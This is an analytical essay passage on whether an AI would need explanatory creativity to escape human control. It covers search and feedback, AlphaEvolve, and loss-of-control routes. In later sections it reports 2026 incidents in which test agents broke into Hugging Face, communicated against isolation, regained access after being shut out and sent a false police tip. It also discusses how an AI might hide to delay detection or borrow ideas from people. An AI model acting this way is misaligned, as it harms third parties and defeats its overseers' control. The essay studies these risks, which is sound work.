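Recombination can produce any idea that anyone could write down, if the parts are small enough. Newton needed only a fixed set of letters and symbols to write out his theory, and every program is a string of 0s and 1s. Recombination sounds limiting because people usually picture larger parts, such as ready-made sentences. Wiggins builds this into his framework by treating the rules of any style of thinking as sequences of symbols from some alphabet.

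This universality argument is sound, but it shows only that a machine's limits lie in how it searches rather than in what it can express. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts of a thousand characters. Nearly all are gibberish, and most of the readable ones are false or pointless. Knowing that the right theory of dark matter is somewhere among these texts doesn't help anyone find it. A fallibilist can accept the argument and say that creativity is the ability to find the good texts. Wiggins calls the lack of this ability *generative uninspiration*, which occurs when the space contains valuable ideas but the creator's technique never reaches any of them.

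The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out a more sophisticated version in the 1960s. It builds on Bayesian updating, which assigns each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Deutsch objects that Bayesian updating only shifts confidence among existing guesses and cannot produce new ones. He doesn't think of evidence as raising confidence at all. When Patel asked how he would describe an experiment that strongly favoured the leading interpretation of quantum mechanics, Deutsch said it would give people more arguments against rival ideas, including rivals nobody had thought of yet.

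Solomonoff's method begins with all the guesses already in place. It considers every program that a universal computer could run, and gives a program of length L bits the weight 2^−L, so that each additional bit halves the weight. If x is the data so far, the total weight behind it is

M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p), added up over every program p whose output begins with x

The method predicts the next bit by comparing M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. Suppose the data are 01010101. One program prints 01 forever. Another prints 01 four times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but if the second program is ten bits longer, it has only 1/1,024 of the weight. Going by these two programs alone, the odds are about a thousand to one that the next bit is 0. If it is 1, the first program no longer fits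 the data, and the method uses only the second to predict later bits.

Supporters say this answers Deutsch, because nobody has to invent a new guess if every computable guess was on the list from the start. For example, the list included the tilt of the Earth's axis, in the form of a program that calculates the sun's height for any place and date, before the Greeks tried to explain winter.

One reply is that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. No program can work out the weights exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a while ever will. One can approximate them by going through the programs in order of length, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits, the length of about 38 typed characters. A deeper reply is that listing every possible idea does not identify the good ones. The programs also only have to predict, so one that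 gives the right height for the sun may contain nothing that a person would recognize as an explanation.

Solomonoff induction refutes the claim that a Bayesian cannot accommodate new ideas, but neither it nor Popper's theory explains how a finite machine could find a good one.

### How feedback shortens a search

Suppose the solution to some problem is one particular string of 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings, so guessing blindly takes about 10³⁰ tries. A computer making a billion guesses a second would need a few thousand times the age of the universe.

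Now suppose an evaluator gives one point for each correct bit. Start with a random string, which will have about 50 bits wrong. Flip one bit at random, and keep the change if the score is no worse. When k bits are wrong, the chance of flipping one of them is k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k tries on average. The whole search takes about

100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450 tries

A cruder version gives each bit a 1% chance of flipping on each try and takes roughly a thousand tries. Neither version involves any understanding of what the string is for.

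If the evaluator gives a point only for the complete string, the same procedure is hopeless. Every wrong string scores zero, so every change counts as "no worse", selection gives no help, and the search wanders at random. Between these extremes, the evaluator might reward each finished block of bits. The search can then guess at one block until it scores and move on to the next.

| What earns a point | Approximate number of tries |
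|---|---|
| Each correct bit | 450 |
| Each complete block of 10 bits | 10,000 |
| Each complete block of 20 bits | 5 million |
| Each complete block of 50 bits | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Only the complete string | 10³⁰ |

The string is the same length in every row. The searches differ only in how far they must go between signs of progress.

Better guesses can make up for poor feedback. If a guesser has a 90% chance of getting each bit right, independently of the others, it will hit the complete string about once in 38,000 tries, even with no partial credit. At 99% it needs about three tries. A language model improves a search in roughly this way, since its guesses resemble things that have worked before. The fallibilist replies that people supplied that knowledge and that it stops helping when a problem is really new. It can even make guesses worse than chance. A guesser whose experience misleads it,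 like Russell's chicken, might have only a 40% chance on each bit. It would then need about 6 × 10³⁹ tries, billions of times as many as it would need by tossing a coin for each bit.

### Does discovery need anything more than variation and selection?

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all real gains in knowledge come from *blind variation and selective retention*. This process requires mechanisms for producing variations, selecting among them consistently, and preserving the ones selected. A variation is blind in Campbell's sense if whoever produces it cannot know beforehand that it will succeed, except so far as earlier knowledge covers the case. It need not be random. Shortcuts are common, but he thought each one embodies knowledge gained earlier by the same process. For instance, people can find the furniture in a room by looking instead of bumping into it,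 but their eyes evolved through variation and selection.

Campbell's account is close to Popper's, with variation replacing conjecture and selection replacing criticism. That makes it awkward for a fallibilist to treat variation and selection as a poor substitute for thought.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar argument about AI in 2026. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he thinks discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and that a model which only imitates its training data mainly lacks evaluation. A purely generative model may well produce a valuable new idea, but it can't recognize it, so the idea is lost.

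Sutton's complaint doesn't extend to systems that test what they produce. He credits several of them with "true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaZero and AlphaProof. Before each move in its practice games, AlphaZero looks ahead through possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves and to estimate who is winning. The look-ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggested, so AlphaZero adjusts the network towards those moves and towards the actual result of the game, and then plays again. AlphaProof does something comparable in mathematics. It proposes steps in a formal language, a proof checker accepts or rejects them, and the system learns from the proofs that pass. (AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also on Sutton's list but fits less well, because it learned mainly from shapes that scientists had already determined.)

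Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, discuss the creativity researcher Mark Runco's objection that AI output is "pseudo-creativity", because a machine doesn't find its own problems and has no motive of its own for solving them. They wonder whether this matters for practical reasoning, since nobody would say a jet is pseudo-flying just because it flies differently from an albatross. Their own doubts are about performance. They argue that today's systems fail in ways that reveal shallow pattern-matching, and that any understanding in the tests that guide these systems came from outside the systems.

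The better fallibilist objection to Sutton is that people can criticize both a theory and the standard by which they judged it, whereas AlphaZero cannot evaluate whether winning is a worthwhile goal. Sutton would like to automate this too, with agents that keep varying, testing and renewing themselves over long periods, but this is still an aim. According to The Decoder, nobody yet knows how far his approach extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

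### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced for scientific and algorithmic discovery, shows what a good evaluator can do for a language model. A user supplies a description of the problem, a first program, which may be very crude, and the code that serves as the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then goes through the same cycle many times:

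1. It picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast model contributes a wide range of suggestions and a stronger one contributes deeper suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs the altered programs and scores them.
4. The best of them go into the database, where they can become the parents of later programs.

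A search like this can easily fill its database with near-copies of one mediocre success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two precautions that AlphaEvolve takes. An island model keeps separate populations of programs that develop mostly on their own. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as each length, even when programs of another kind score higher.

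In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues usually had a language model write programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than programs that produce it directly. One such object was a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow, computationally intensive suggestion from the language model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials. Programs that searched widely tended to do well at the start, and programs that made fine adjustments replaced them later.

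AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64, and the best general method since 1969 had taken 49. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues extended the list to 67 problems. For one of them, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. Outside mathematics, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped a model find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and that it proposed a counterintuitive circuit so efficient that engineers built it into Google's next AI chips.

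AlphaEvolve did not have to explain any of this. In mathematics, people or other programs often worked out afterwards why a construction succeeded. Some of the constructions inspired papers by Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors.

### What do these searches actually change?

A better score could come from a new method, from adjusting the numbers in an old one, or from exploiting a weakness in the evaluator. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems of the same general type as AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical settings. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. Edits that changed a program's basic structure were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about one and a half times those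 of other edits.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used a standard method to tune only the numbers in them, with 24 tests for each program. For 13 of the 15 programs compared, this matched or beat the final result of the whole evolutionary run. Much of the late progress in those runs was therefore tuning. On programming contests, two of the four systems often improved their scores on the public tests while doing no better, or worse, on hidden ones. On one contest problem, one system gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost about 1,600 despite a higher public score, because it had overfitted to the public tests.

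*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about how much the evolution contributes. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, with asking a language model for many separate programs and picking the best. With the same budget of $20 per problem, the simple method did at least as well on four of nine mathematical problems. A slightly more complex method, which showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring high scorers, did at least as well on six. In terms of the 100-bit example, the language model's guesses were already so good that selection could add little. Selection may matter more on harder problems. In a problem about packing spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres and the simple methods reached 438, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much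 larger budget.

The strongest evidence for the fallibilists comes from a problem that Gideoni and colleagues reformulated. AlphaEvolve and all three of the other methods had improved the record on it from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. All the methods they ran on the new version reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. In Boden's terms, the researchers had transformed the space that the methods then explored. Gideoni and colleagues call this a "confined" form of open-endedness.

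Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve can take people a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues say it usually took them a few hours at most, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when a problem had no smooth score to optimize.

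All this shows where the understanding came from in these systems, but not that only people can provide it. A formulation is also a string, so a language model can propose one. Scoring it is harder, because its value becomes clear only after a search has used it. A system could test formulations by running one search inside another, which would take a lot of computation, but it would still need an outer standard to decide which formulations answer the original question and which replace it with an easier one.

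### Knowledge that nobody understands

Deutsch concedes that evolution, through selection, has filled animals' genes with knowledge that neither evolution nor the animals can explain. He thinks a wolf needs much more programming to chase a rabbit than a person needs to tell a scary story about a wolf round a campfire. Yet he counts only the story as creative, because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances.

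Patel didn't accept that this covers the cat that jumps on a door handle. He described the cat as going through a small cycle of conjecture and refutation, in which it theorizes that pushing the handle will open the door and tests the theory by jumping. He also found it hard to imagine how a cat's ancestors could have acquired genetic knowledge about metal rods that move wooden planks. Deutsch's answer, that a program for jumping onto branches would work on handles too, is plausible, but it weakens his claim that reach, the power to solve problems nobody had in mind, is a distinctive virtue of explanations. If a program that evolved among branches can open doors, then unexplained knowledge also has some reach.

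Evolution can also beat people who have explanations. Doctors in Britain began to use the antibiotic methicillin in 1959, and within about two years they had found staphylococcus bacteria that resisted it. The bacteria evolved this resistance without any theory of antibiotics, although chemists had a fairly good one. Natural selection evaluated the variants very well, because a bacterium that survives even a slightly stronger dose leaves more descendants.

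A fallibilist can cite smallpox in response. The virus evolved under the same kind of selection, and people still eradicated it in the 1970s through vaccination and case tracing. The contest with bacteria is also unsettled, because people have responded with new drugs and better hygiene. The two cases suggest that blind selection does best against inventive people when it gets a great many tries, no single failure sets it back much, and small improvements help immediately. People guarding an AI therefore have reason to prevent all three conditions.

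### When progress first looks like failure

Selection handles the problem of Deutsch's dog in the bush badly, because keeping only changes that score no worse rules out any step that makes things temporarily worse.

The 100-bit example shows how much a misleading score can hinder a search. Suppose the solution is a string of 100 ones, but every other string earns a point for each zero. The search will climb steadily to 100 zeros and stay there. The clumsier method, which has a one-in-a-hundred chance of flipping each bit, could still escape by flipping all the bits at once, but the chance of that is 10⁻²⁰⁰ on each try. Blind guessing, which ignores the score, would be far quicker.

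The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call such objectives deceptive. A robot rewarded for approaching the exit of a maze will drive into a dead end beside the exit and stay there, when it should first have gone the other way. Stanley thinks all ambitious goals are like this, according to Budd and Scarfe, who have interviewed him several times. In his view, the stepping stones to such a goal look unrelated to it, and people usually can't identify them in advance. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site, and working for one pay rise after another in an ordinary job is very unlikely to make someone a billionaire. Stanley advises dropping the objective and looking for novelty. When Lehman and Stanley selected simulated robots for doing things earlier robots had not done, the robots solved a difficult maze far more often than robots selected for getting closer to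 the exit.

However, searching for novelty would be an odd strategy for an AI trying to escape. The world offers far more new things to try than a maze does, so the system would spend most of its effort on things that had no bearing on escape, and people would have plenty of time to notice.

Planning is a more promising way out of the trap. AlphaZero will sacrifice a valuable piece if doing so improves its chances of winning, because it can use the rules of chess to look past the loss. The dog can't look past the next tug. An AI with a good enough model of its situation could likewise accept a setback now for an advantage later. It could learn such a model from what people have written, if the situation resembled ones they had written about. Otherwise, it might have to work out why things happen before it could tell which setbacks were worth accepting. The fallibilist can then reasonably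 say that it needs a new explanation.

Some ideas have no visible use until long after someone thinks of them. The Greek mathematician Apollonius studied the ellipse in about 200 BC, some 1,800 years before Kepler used it to describe the orbits of the planets. A search that kept only what improved the astronomy of 200 BC would have discarded the ellipse. People kept it because they found it beautiful, and they taught it to one another for centuries without any practical reward. An AI with access to human writing inherits ideas like that, along with many that nobody has found a use for yet, and may need only to notice which of them fits its problem. But it inherits only what people thought of and bothered to keep. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, and that idea doesn't improve results until several others are in place, a search that keeps only what scores well will discard it each time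 it turns up.

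## Which routes to loss of control would need a new explanation?

Whether an AI would need an idea that nobody has had depends on how people lose control of it. An AI might spread by copying itself without any aim. Institutions might gradually become unable to manage without AI systems. An agent might break its limits while trying to finish an assigned task. Or an AI might have to resist, for a long time, people who know what it is doing and are trying to stop it. These cases differ in what the AI would need to know and how much opposition it would face.

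### Things that spread without an aim

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Morris seems to have wanted it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how often it should copy itself onto machines that already had it, and copies piled up until the machines could do little else. By the usual estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, most of them within a day. A friend of Morris's tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but hardly anyone saw them in time because the worm had disrupted the network.

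The worm contained no explanation, yet the person who made it lost control of it. Other programmers were still able to contain it. People at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took copies apart, worked out how the worm spread, and sent out repairs within about two days. The worm could not adapt to the repairs.

Epidemiologists describe contests like this with a number called R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. Smallpox had an R of roughly 5 among people with no immunity. If vaccination protects a fraction v of the population, then

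R = 5 × (1 − v)

which drops below 1 once v passes 80%.

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease, 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching it, and many poor countries had little hope of vaccinating 80% of their people. A few months earlier, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had run short of vaccine and vaccinated only the people around each known case. The outbreak stopped while much of the population was still unprotected, and health workers in other countries took up the method. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977.

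Both of these stories end as a fallibilist would expect, but the story of the cane toad does not. In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry released about 2,400 young toads to eat the beetles damaging the cane. The toads mostly left the beetles alone, and Australia now has about 200 million toads. In ninety years nobody has found a way to get rid of them at a bearable cost, though people understand toads well and very much want them gone. So something can get permanently beyond human control without explaining anything, even when the people trying to control it can explain a great deal.

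Australians can't control the toads, but they still control the country. An AI that spread in the same way would also be more of a nuisance than a catastrophe unless its copies did serious damage, which would make people try much harder to remove it. The largest AI models also don't spread as easily as toads, because each copy needs expensive chips, whose owners pay for the electricity and may notice that something else is using the chips. This protection depends on the models' size and cost, so it would shrink if small models became capable enough, whether or not they could explain anything.

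### Handing over control bit by bit

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It started again in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disable the satellites. The navy had come to depend on the satellites only because they worked well. It could reverse its decision because other people, including teachers at the US Merchant Marine Academy, still had the skill.

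Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over whole societies in a similar way. Governments and businesses have had to take some notice of ordinary people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and sometimes soldiers. If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most jobs, this need weakens, and an organization that keeps people in charge risks losing out to one that doesn't. No AI has to be hostile for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats the process as unintentional and as the combined effect of many AI systems. In the version it models, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities.

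The AI systems in this story only need to know how to do jobs that people already do, and much of that knowledge is in manuals, records and past examples. Nobody is trying to outwit the systems, and the people who might object are busy competing with one another.

A fallibilist can answer that an AI without explanatory creativity could never do *every* job. A company would eventually face a problem that nobody had met before, and if it had dismissed all its inventive people, it would lose to a company that had kept some. That seems right, but only the inventive people would keep their bargaining power. If a country of 50 million needed 100,000 of them to keep solving new problems, the other 49.9 million would lose the power that came from doing ordinary work, and the 100,000 might not use theirs on everyone else's behalf.

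Another objection is that the process might stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. If millions of people lost their incomes, AI companies might run short of customers, or voters might turn against them before it was too late. This is a good reason to doubt that the handover would ever be complete, but it doesn't support the necessity claim, because the same economic or political pressures could stop a creative AI too.

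On this route, people would need the new explanations, not AIs. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing gradual disempowerment would take international coordination, regulation and large social changes "grounded in novel fundamental research". In other words, nobody yet knows how to keep an economy working for people who are no longer needed to run it. If people fail to work that out, they could lose control to AIs that have never created a new explanation.

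### Steps that help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea *instrumental convergence*. Agents with different goals have reason to pursue the same things because some things are useful for almost any goal.

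Suppose somebody asks an agent to translate a thousand documents by Friday, but its allowance of computing time will run out on Wednesday. The agent can't finish without more computing time, whatever the documents are about. It also can't finish if somebody switches it off.

A small calculation shows why the particular goal hardly matters. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. Suppose too that its goal is random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be best for that goal. Staying on is then better for nine goals out of ten. If staying on leaves n outcomes open, it is better for a fraction n/(n + 1) of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

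To act on this, an agent needs to know which actions lead to which results and to be able to plan a few steps ahead. It doesn't need new science. Everyone knows that a computer can't finish a task without power, and manuals explain how organizations share out computing time. The agent wouldn't have to create a new explanation to discover that an administrator's password would be useful. It might well have to create new explanations to get better technology, which is also on Bostrom's list of convergent aims.

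The argument is about what would help an agent, which may differ from what the agent will do. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they train models to stop when told to. A model that had learned this thoroughly would leave the password alone, however useful it was. We therefore need evidence of how agents actually behave, and a lot of it was available in 2026.

### What agents did in 2026

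In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. The agents went beyond the test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They apparently attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, because many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a person.

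Most of this fits instrumental convergence. The investigators had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring and 66 as more broadly interested in gaining credentials or computing infrastructure, though the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. Self-preservation is the exception, because some agents risked their own chance of passing, or cut their own runs short, so that the others could learn something. Bostrom's argument can partly accommodate this, since an agent has reason to keep running only while doing so serves its goal.

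As far as anyone has reported, the agents did not need a new scientific theory. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes one episode as "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools", which is recombination. But the agents also found previously unreported software flaws, which is harder to classify. The flaws were of familiar types, so a fallibilist could compare finding them to finding a good chess move in a new position. If that is right, an agent can exceed its limits without explanatory creativity. One could also say that the agents worked out why a particular program would misbehave, and that this is a small new explanation. Current models would then already have a little explanatory creativity, and the necessity claim would give no reassurance about them.

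The agents also wrongly concluded, from a paper about the test, that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out early on. A fallibilist may reasonably see this as a failure to criticize a borrowed theory, but the mistake made the agents more dangerous, because they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out about the scoring.

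Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. It had locked the remaining agents out by 13 July, two days after the break-in began, though it did not yet know whose they were. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day, and by 25 July had stopped training and running the model that had done most of the damage. Earlier signs included unauthorized messages that agents had been leaving one another since May and an alert on 27 June, after which OpenAI's staff advised that the test need not stop.

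Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems during tests in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic did not discover one of the cases, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of the 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations.

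The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, some on US government websites, and calls their real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from 18 July in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations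 until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

No AI is known to have stayed permanently beyond human control in any of these incidents. The incidents show that an agent can exceed its limits while pursuing an ordinary task, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it could keep evading control once people were determined to stop it. Even at Hugging Face, a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, so the defenders never had to fight the whole group for long.

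### When people fight back

The fallibilist argument that people can keep inventing countermeasures is most convincing about a long contest with alert opponents. The July incident suggests how the early rounds of such a contest might go. OpenAI's staff had just discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. On 5 and 6 July they revoked the agents' access and closed the openings they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found other ways through. On 19 July agents running a different model regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI then took much broader measures, withdrawing the service from its research environment, blocking the tests' outside connections and shutting down the model. The report does not describe any agent getting round these measures.

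One agent that lost its access at Hugging Face guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Overload is a common reason for a server to stop responding, but in this case people were deliberately shutting the agent out. The mistake illustrates the fallibilist's point, because the agent needed to understand that its situation had changed in kind and instead treated the change as a familiar technical fault. Another agent correctly worked out that its credentials no longer worked and told the others.

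The broad measures worked partly because OpenAI owned the machines and could do without the tests for a while. A country would find it harder to shut down an AI that ran its hospitals and power stations. A gradual handover can therefore decide a later contest, because it removes shutdown, the simplest countermeasure, before the contest begins.

Even a perfect countermeasure is useless if it comes too late. Let D be the time people take to detect the problem, C the time they take to create a countermeasure, and A the time they take to apply it widely enough. Let I be the time until the damage becomes irreversible. People keep control if

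D + C + A < I

Explanatory creativity mainly shortens C, which is often not the largest part of the delay. Edward Jenner tested vaccination against smallpox in 1796, but eliminating the disease took another 181 years. In July 2026 OpenAI received its decisive alert eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

OpenAI says the July agents needed less than 13 hours after first running commands on a Hugging Face machine to gain administrative access across several groups of machines. The agents made little effort to hide from people. An AI that tried hard to hide might make D much longer than eight days. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a "major warning shot" and says it might be the last one people get. That is a personal opinion, but the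 worry is sensible, because people can count on warnings only while AI systems are bad at concealing what they do.

People can shorten D too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that monitors for attempts to break out of a test. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. D is close to zero for those attempts, so an AI would need to try something the system didn't detect. That might require a new idea, or only a variation that nobody had thought to include.

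For now, the evidence favours people in a long contest with AI. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* cites a May 2026 METR report, which found that agents could secretly start small rogue operations but that these would collapse under a thorough investigation. This only partly supports the fallibilist view, because agents may also fail because they are careless or bad at planning, and developers are working on both problems.

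In Walker's transcript, Deutsch and Pinker give another reason for optimism. They argue that an AI could not suddenly become all-powerful, because it would have to learn about the world through experiments, which take time however fast the AI thinks. The argument is strong for an AI that needs new knowledge of physics or medicine. It is weaker for software, where an agent can run an experiment in seconds, and it does not apply to an AI that could do irreversible damage with existing knowledge. Pinker was less confident about people who misuse AI on purpose. When asked about them, he raised the question of whether defenders would outsmart attackers and said, "I think we don't know the answer."

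One of the main questions in the dispute is therefore whether existing knowledge is enough to cause irreversible damage. Some irreversible damage clearly takes very little knowledge, since death is permanent and armies with no original ideas have killed millions. But killing many people does not necessarily take away the survivors' ability to respond. After the worst wars and plagues in history, enough people were left to rebuild. To cause a permanent loss of control, an AI would have to do something worse than any of these, or keep people from recovering afterwards. Preventing recovery would bring the AI back into a long contest with inventive opponents, a situation that favors the fallibilist's argument.

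### Could it borrow the ideas it lacked?

If an AI in such a contest did need an explanation it could not create, it might still get one from somebody else. A company director with no talent for chemistry can hire chemists, and an AI with money and an email account might do the same. It could also wait for someone to publish the answer, or ask people who didn't know what they were helping with.

One of the July agents considered writing to a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get into a system. The agents seem to have been able to send the request and to have decided against it. Their reluctance is encouraging, but it came from something like a scruple, which a different model might not have.

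Getting useful ideas from people is hard because the AI has to understand its problem well enough to describe it, and then tell good answers from bad ones. The agent that blamed an overloaded server, for example, would have asked for help with overloaded servers. The people guarding the AI would also keep their newest measures secret, and anyone the AI consulted might become suspicious and warn them.

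If borrowing worked even once, though, the necessity claim would be false, because it says that the AI itself must have explanatory creativity. A fallibilist could retreat to the weaker claim that someone with explanatory creativity has to contribute, knowingly or not, whenever the AI needs an idea that doesn't exist yet. This is much more plausible but much less comforting, since on Deutsch's view about eight billion people have explanatory creativity, and the AI would need help from only a few of them.

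The table sets out where this leaves the necessity claim on each route.

| Route | Knowledge the AI needs | Opposition | Does the necessity claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread without an aim | A way to make copies that keep working, which can be built in from the start | None at first, then strong if the copies do damage | No. Cane toads spread beyond control without explaining anything, though nothing like this has yet cost people control of a society. |
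| Gradual handover | How to do existing jobs well enough, most of which people already know | Weak and divided | No. People may need new explanations to prevent it, but the AI does not need any to take part. |
| An agent exceeding its limits during a task | Planning and existing technical knowledge, perhaps with new flaws of familiar types | Little until somebody notices | No, unless finding such flaws counts as creating explanations, in which case some current models already meet the condition. Lasting escape would usually mean surviving the contest in the next row. |
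| A long contest with people who are alert and adapting | Existing knowledge at first, then answers to countermeasures that nobody has described | Strong and inventive | Probably, provided that people notice in time, can still act, and do not supply the missing ideas themselves. |

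## Do current models produce new conjectures?

In a long contest with alert people, an AI would probably need ideas that nobody has had. This is less reassuring if today's models can already produce such ideas. Fallibilists generally say they can't, but most reached this view before 2026, when AI systems proved, or helped to prove, several of the most famous open statements in mathematics.

Mathematicians use "conjecture" for a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted, while Popper used it for a guess at the solution to a problem. The Riemann hypothesis was a conjecture in the mathematicians' sense from 1859 until 2026, and every idea anyone had in those years about how to prove it was a conjecture in Popper's sense. So a machine that only works on statements other people wrote down may still be making the kind of conjecture fallibilists care about.

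People who ask whether a machine has had a new idea might mean any of four things, all of which the mathematician Leonhard Euler did in his work on the bridges of Königsberg. The city had seven bridges, and its residents wondered whether anyone could walk across each of them exactly once. In 1736 Euler *proved* that nobody could. He *invented a method* for this, ignoring the map and counting only how many bridges touched each piece of land. He also *posed a new claim* without proving it, that such a walk exists whenever no more than two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges. Nobody published a proof of that claim until 1873. Euler also *chose the problem*, although he had at first thought it had little to do with mathematics.

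### Proving what other people have stated

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, all written by a model it had not yet made public. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). For 42% it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

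People had chosen the problems the model worked on. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced no publishable result on more than 90% of them. But specialists had also failed to solve these problems, in some cases for decades.

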